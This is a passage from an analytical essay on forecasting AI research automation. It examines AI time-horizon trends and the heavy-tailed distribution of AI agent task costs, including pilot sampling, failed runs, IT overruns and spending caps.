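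Tadepalli's result uses only the growth rate of the horizon, so a constant gap would not affect it, but a difference in growth rates would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of that rate on real research work. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting curves of METR's type to these points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 131 days, but capability returns would still be about 2.9 with the other parameters at their baseline values.

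OpenAI's figures fit less well with the assumption that length alone determines what AI can do. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, a much wider gap than between the two length bands. Success also varied among tasks of similar length in METR's suite. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third.

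*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the AI systems' designs useful.

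If some short tasks resist automation because they need judgement, the human share of research does not shrink as the Pareto formula predicts. Suppose such tasks make up 5% of research hours, whatever the horizon. Research output then has a fixed ceiling, so the capability condition in Tadepalli's model fails for every tail index. With no substitution between tasks, the ceiling is 20 times what the human researchers could produce alone. At the baseline elasticity of 0.61, it is about 2,000 times, so research could still speed up greatly before the remaining 5% prevented further gains.

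## Do deployment budgets follow the typical task or the expensive few?

In time-horizon extension, Lifland and Jurkovic require a superhuman coder to be 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best human researchers. They read a METR chart by eye and judged that AI was already about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. They also judged it to be about 5 times faster on average.

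If the forecast had used the median, AI would already have met the cost requirement. It used the average instead, and cut the estimated time needed to reach the required cost and speed from 6.9 months to 4, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30 months. Going from 5–10 times cheaper to 30 times cheaper takes another factor of 3 to 6, which is a third to a half of the full factor of 30 on a logarithmic scale, so keeping 4 of the 6.9 months was slightly cautious.

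The average cost per task is the right figure for anyone who pays for every task, because the median stays the same whether the most expensive task costs $50 or $50,000.

### A thousand tasks at a median of $1

If AI's cost as a fraction of human cost has a median of 1/30 and a mean of 1/10, the mean is three times the median. A lognormal with that ratio has a sigma of about 1.5. If the cost per task is lognormal with that sigma and a median of $1, the mean is exp(1.5²/2), or $3.08, so a company that budgets $1,000 for 1,000 tasks should expect to pay about $3,080.

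More than three-quarters of the tasks cost less than the mean, and one in 20 costs more than about $12. The most expensive 10% of tasks account for 59% of spending, and the most expensive 1% account for 20%.

The company could first run a pilot of 30 tasks and average their costs. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation, here 2.9 times the mean, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. That gives 2.9/√30, or 53% of the mean, and reducing it to 10% would take about 850 tasks. A 30-task pilot also tends to underestimate the mean. About 74% of such pilots contain no task from the most expensive 1%, and those pilots average about $2.48 per task, a fifth too low.

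An analyst who assumes that task costs are lognormal can estimate the mean and spread of their logarithms from the pilot and use those to calculate the average cost, which lowers the standard error to about 40%. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the expensive tasks missing from the pilot follow the same distribution as the ordinary tasks in it.

### When the average never settles

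Pilots are much less reliable if task costs follow a Pareto distribution. If the tail index k is below 2, the variance is infinite and the standard-error formula no longer works. For k between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average of n tasks shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/k)), more slowly than the usual 1/√n. The table uses Pareto distributions with a median cost of $1.

| Tail index | Mean cost | Share of spending on the most expensive 1% | Tasks needed to halve the pilot's error |
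|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.19 | 5% | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | $1.89 | 22% | 8 times as many |
| 1.3 | $2.54 | 35% | 20 times as many |
| 1.1 | $5.86 | 66% | about 2,000 times as many |
| 1 or less | infinite | undefined | no number is enough |

At an index of exactly 1, the average cost in a large sample typically rises by about 35 cents each time the number of tasks doubles, and it never levels off. In practice, people stop a task when they run out of money or patience, so the average depends on the largest bill anyone would allow, which a pilot cannot measure.

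### What coding agents cost in practice

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published records of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A session is one continuing conversation. The median session has one request from the developer, while the mean is about nine. Zhu and colleagues priced all usage at the providers' list prices. The table compares their percentiles with a lognormal that has the same mean and median.

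| | Mean | Median | Mean / median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, actual | $1.01 | $0.33 | 3.1 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Requests, lognormal | $1.01 | $0.33 | 3.1 | $2.24 | $10.70 |
| Sessions, actual | $9.70 | $0.61 | 15.9 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Sessions, lognormal | $9.70 | $0.61 | 15.9 | $12.40 | $145 |

The lognormal for requests has a sigma of 1.5, as in the $1 example. For sessions, sigma is about 2.4, so the average from a pilot of 30 sessions would have a standard error nearly three times the true mean.

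The lognormal fits these percentiles fairly well, but other curves could too. The cost of a session rises 13-fold from the 90th to the 99th percentile, as it would in a Pareto tail with an index of 0.89. If the tail continued at that rate, the mean would be infinite, whereas the lognormal's tail gets thinner and its mean is finite. The published percentiles stop at the 99th, so they can't distinguish the two. More sessions from the same 43 people might not help much, since a few heavy users could account for most of the long sessions.

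Part of the skew arises because agents send the model the whole conversation so far at every step. Providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has recently processed, but agents resend so much of it that it made up 59.5% of the total cost. Each step therefore costs more than the last, so a session's cost grows faster than its length. The mean number of steps that followed a tool's output was about five times the median, while the mean cost was 16 times the median cost. In *TurnCost* (2026), an analysis of two agent programs and two models, the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, and the size of the tools' outputs accounts for 4%.

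### Repeating a task or trying a new one

Costs also vary when an agent repeats the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, it used 30 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model 2,700 times on five tasks and found that the cost of repeats under identical settings typically differed by a factor of 1.34 (one standard deviation on a log scale).

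Both results imply a sigma of roughly 0.3 for repeated runs of the same task. If the sigma across different requests is 1.5, repeats account for only about 4% of the variance of the logarithm. A company with money for 30 pilot runs should therefore spend it on 30 different tasks. Smékal's attempt to predict the cost of an unseen task supports this. The typical error was 161% without a trial run and 36% after one run, which cost 11 cents, but ten runs only cut it to 25%. The 161% is uncertain because it comes from five tasks. Bai and colleagues also found that the most expensive tasks varied most between runs, so 0.3 may be too low for the tasks that add most to the bill.

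Expensive tasks are hard to identify in advance. Software engineers had rated the 500 problems by how long a person would need, but these ratings predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their own token use, every model guessed too low, and the highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39. The weak link between human time and token use also limits what a forecaster can infer about AI's costs from METR's human task times.

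### Paying for failures

A budget also has to cover failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and took four times as long. If a successful run costs $1 and a failed run costs $1.27, the total cost per success is $2.27 when half of all runs succeed and about $6 when one in five does.

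The difference is larger on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that measures progress over several hours, models cost an average of $48.40 per task, and most of the spending went to tasks they did not solve. Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.71 per task but $19 per solved task, which implies it solved about one in five. GPT-6-astra solved the most tasks, at $838 per solved task.

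The software around the model also affects cost. According to the evidence reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), the cost per finished feature varies about 2.5-fold between agent programs that use the same model on the same feature. A pilot with one program may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of using another.

### Overruns in IT projects

The largest dataset on extreme costs in computing predates AI agents. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8.

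A Pareto tail fitted to projects that cost more than twice their estimate has a density exponent of 2.3. That corresponds to a tail index of 1.3, so the mean is finite and the variance infinite. *Author's clarification* (2023), a later note to the paper, reports that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects went over budget and 495 cost more than twice their estimate. If those 495 follow the fitted curve, they cost on average 8.7 times their estimate, and about a tenth of the projects account for half of the mean ratio of cost to estimate across all projects.

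The data support a very heavy tail more firmly than any particular tail index. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues started the tail at a point between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate, the index fell below 1, and they concluded that IT projects have no finite average overrun, although their main fit has one. A newsletter by Percival reports a comparison of project types in which the index for IT is 0.92. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' tests rejected a lognormal tail, but they fitted that tail to only about 100 projects.

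Ratios can also be a poor guide to total spending. The largest overrun, 280 times the estimate, was on a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. One $8.7 billion project accounts for 15% of the $56.5 billion spent on the whole sample.

The sample probably leaves out worse results. Only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached shared data, and firms that track their costs carefully may also control them better. It also excludes cancelled projects.

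Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the heavy tail to dependence between the parts of a system, which lets trouble in one part spread to others. Their simulation of 300 linked components produced a similar tail. However, they let the first component's overrun reach 280 because that was the maximum in their data, so the simulation started with an extreme value it was supposed to explain.

People ran these IT projects, and the ratios compare the projects' costs with their estimates, so they don't measure the price of an AI task. They still matter to AI budgets because a company that builds AI into its own systems is also running an IT project.

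### Does a spending cap remove the tail?

If a company stops any task once it has cost a set amount, the choice between the two distributions has little effect on the average cost per task, but it still changes how many tasks remain unfinished. With a limit of $100 per task, the lognormal with a median of $1 and a sigma of 1.5 has a mean of $3.01. A Pareto with the same median and an index of 1 has a mean of $3.15, although its mean is infinite without the cap. The cap stops about one task in 900 under the lognormal and one in 200 under the Pareto.

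Someone still has to finish the stopped tasks. The table uses the lognormal distribution and assumes that every run would eventually succeed and that a person can finish any stopped task for $30, which is 30 times the median AI cost.

| Cap per task | Tasks stopped | Mean AI cost per task | Mean cost including the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $3.08 | $3.08 |
| $33 | 1% | $2.78 | $3.08 |
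| $12 | 5% | $2.31 | $3.81 |
| $2.75 | 25% | $1.32 | $8.82 |

The tighter caps reduce the AI bill but increase the total cost. The best cap under these assumptions is about $60, and it saves only 2%. Caps are much more useful if the expensive runs would have failed anyway.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested token caps in a randomised experiment with 5,835 runs of two open models on small program-repair tasks. The main comparison had 544 runs per condition. Without a cap, the agent solved the task in 73.5% of runs and used 13,720 tokens per success. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, it solved the task in 53.5% of runs and used 1,179 tokens per success, about a twelfth as many.

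A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. If each of them used close to that amount, these runs account for nearly all of the tokens in the uncapped condition. The most expensive runs in this experiment were therefore mostly failures, and a cap somewhat above 1,532 tokens might have kept more of the successes while still saving most of the tokens. Telling the agent about its cap didn't improve its success rate, which was 2.8 points lower than with an unrelated sentence of the same length, a difference that could be due to chance.

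A stopping rule can also depend on the agent's progress instead of its spending. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on real software issues and scored the code at intermediate points. Agents often kept working after their own tests had passed. With perfect hindsight about which passing versions were correct, stopping early would have saved from under 1% to 57% of the cost, depending on the model and the program around it.

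Nobody has that hindsight in practice, so Yang and colleagues tried stopping a run once the same version of the code had passed the agent's own tests twice. In 386 new runs, this saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, although they could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Perfect hindsight at every step, not only after passing tests, would save 73 to 90%. About half of that saving would come from abandoning runs that never succeed, which nobody can reliably identify while they are running.

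*EET* (2026) describes a method that uses experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop a new one. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the cost of one agent program, Agentless, from $13.77 to $6.18, and the share of issues solved rose from 33.2% to 41.0%. For Mini-SWE-Agent, the cost fell from $16.07 to $12.96 and the share solved rose by one percentage point.

### What a cap does to the forecast

METR measures its headline time horizons without a tight spending limit, running each model until more computing stops improving its results. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) uses a METR chart of horizon against spending to work out the cost of an hour of human-equivalent work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes (about $10 per task) and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks ($240 per task).

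A user who stops GPT-5 at $10 per task therefore has a horizon of about 45 minutes instead of two hours. That gap is 1.4 doublings, or about six months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. If the gap stayed constant, a forecast that extends the headline trend would be too early by the same amount for this user. Falling prices would narrow the gap, because $10 would buy more computing each year. Ord found moderate evidence that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which would widen it.

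Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast already contains a cap of this kind. They count a task as done only if AI finishes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. On Ord's figures, human engineers cost at least $120 an hour, so GPT-5 only just met the cost condition on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 did not meet the condition at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, where it cost $350 an hour. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were METR's estimates and could be several times too high.

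If hourly costs do rise with the horizon, the 5- to 10-fold average saving on METR's 2025 tasks will shrink by the time AI can do tasks that take people months. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on that saving when they cut their estimate from 6.9 months to 4. The original 6.9 months was for an AI system that starts at human cost and speed, so it would be the better estimate if the saving disappeared.
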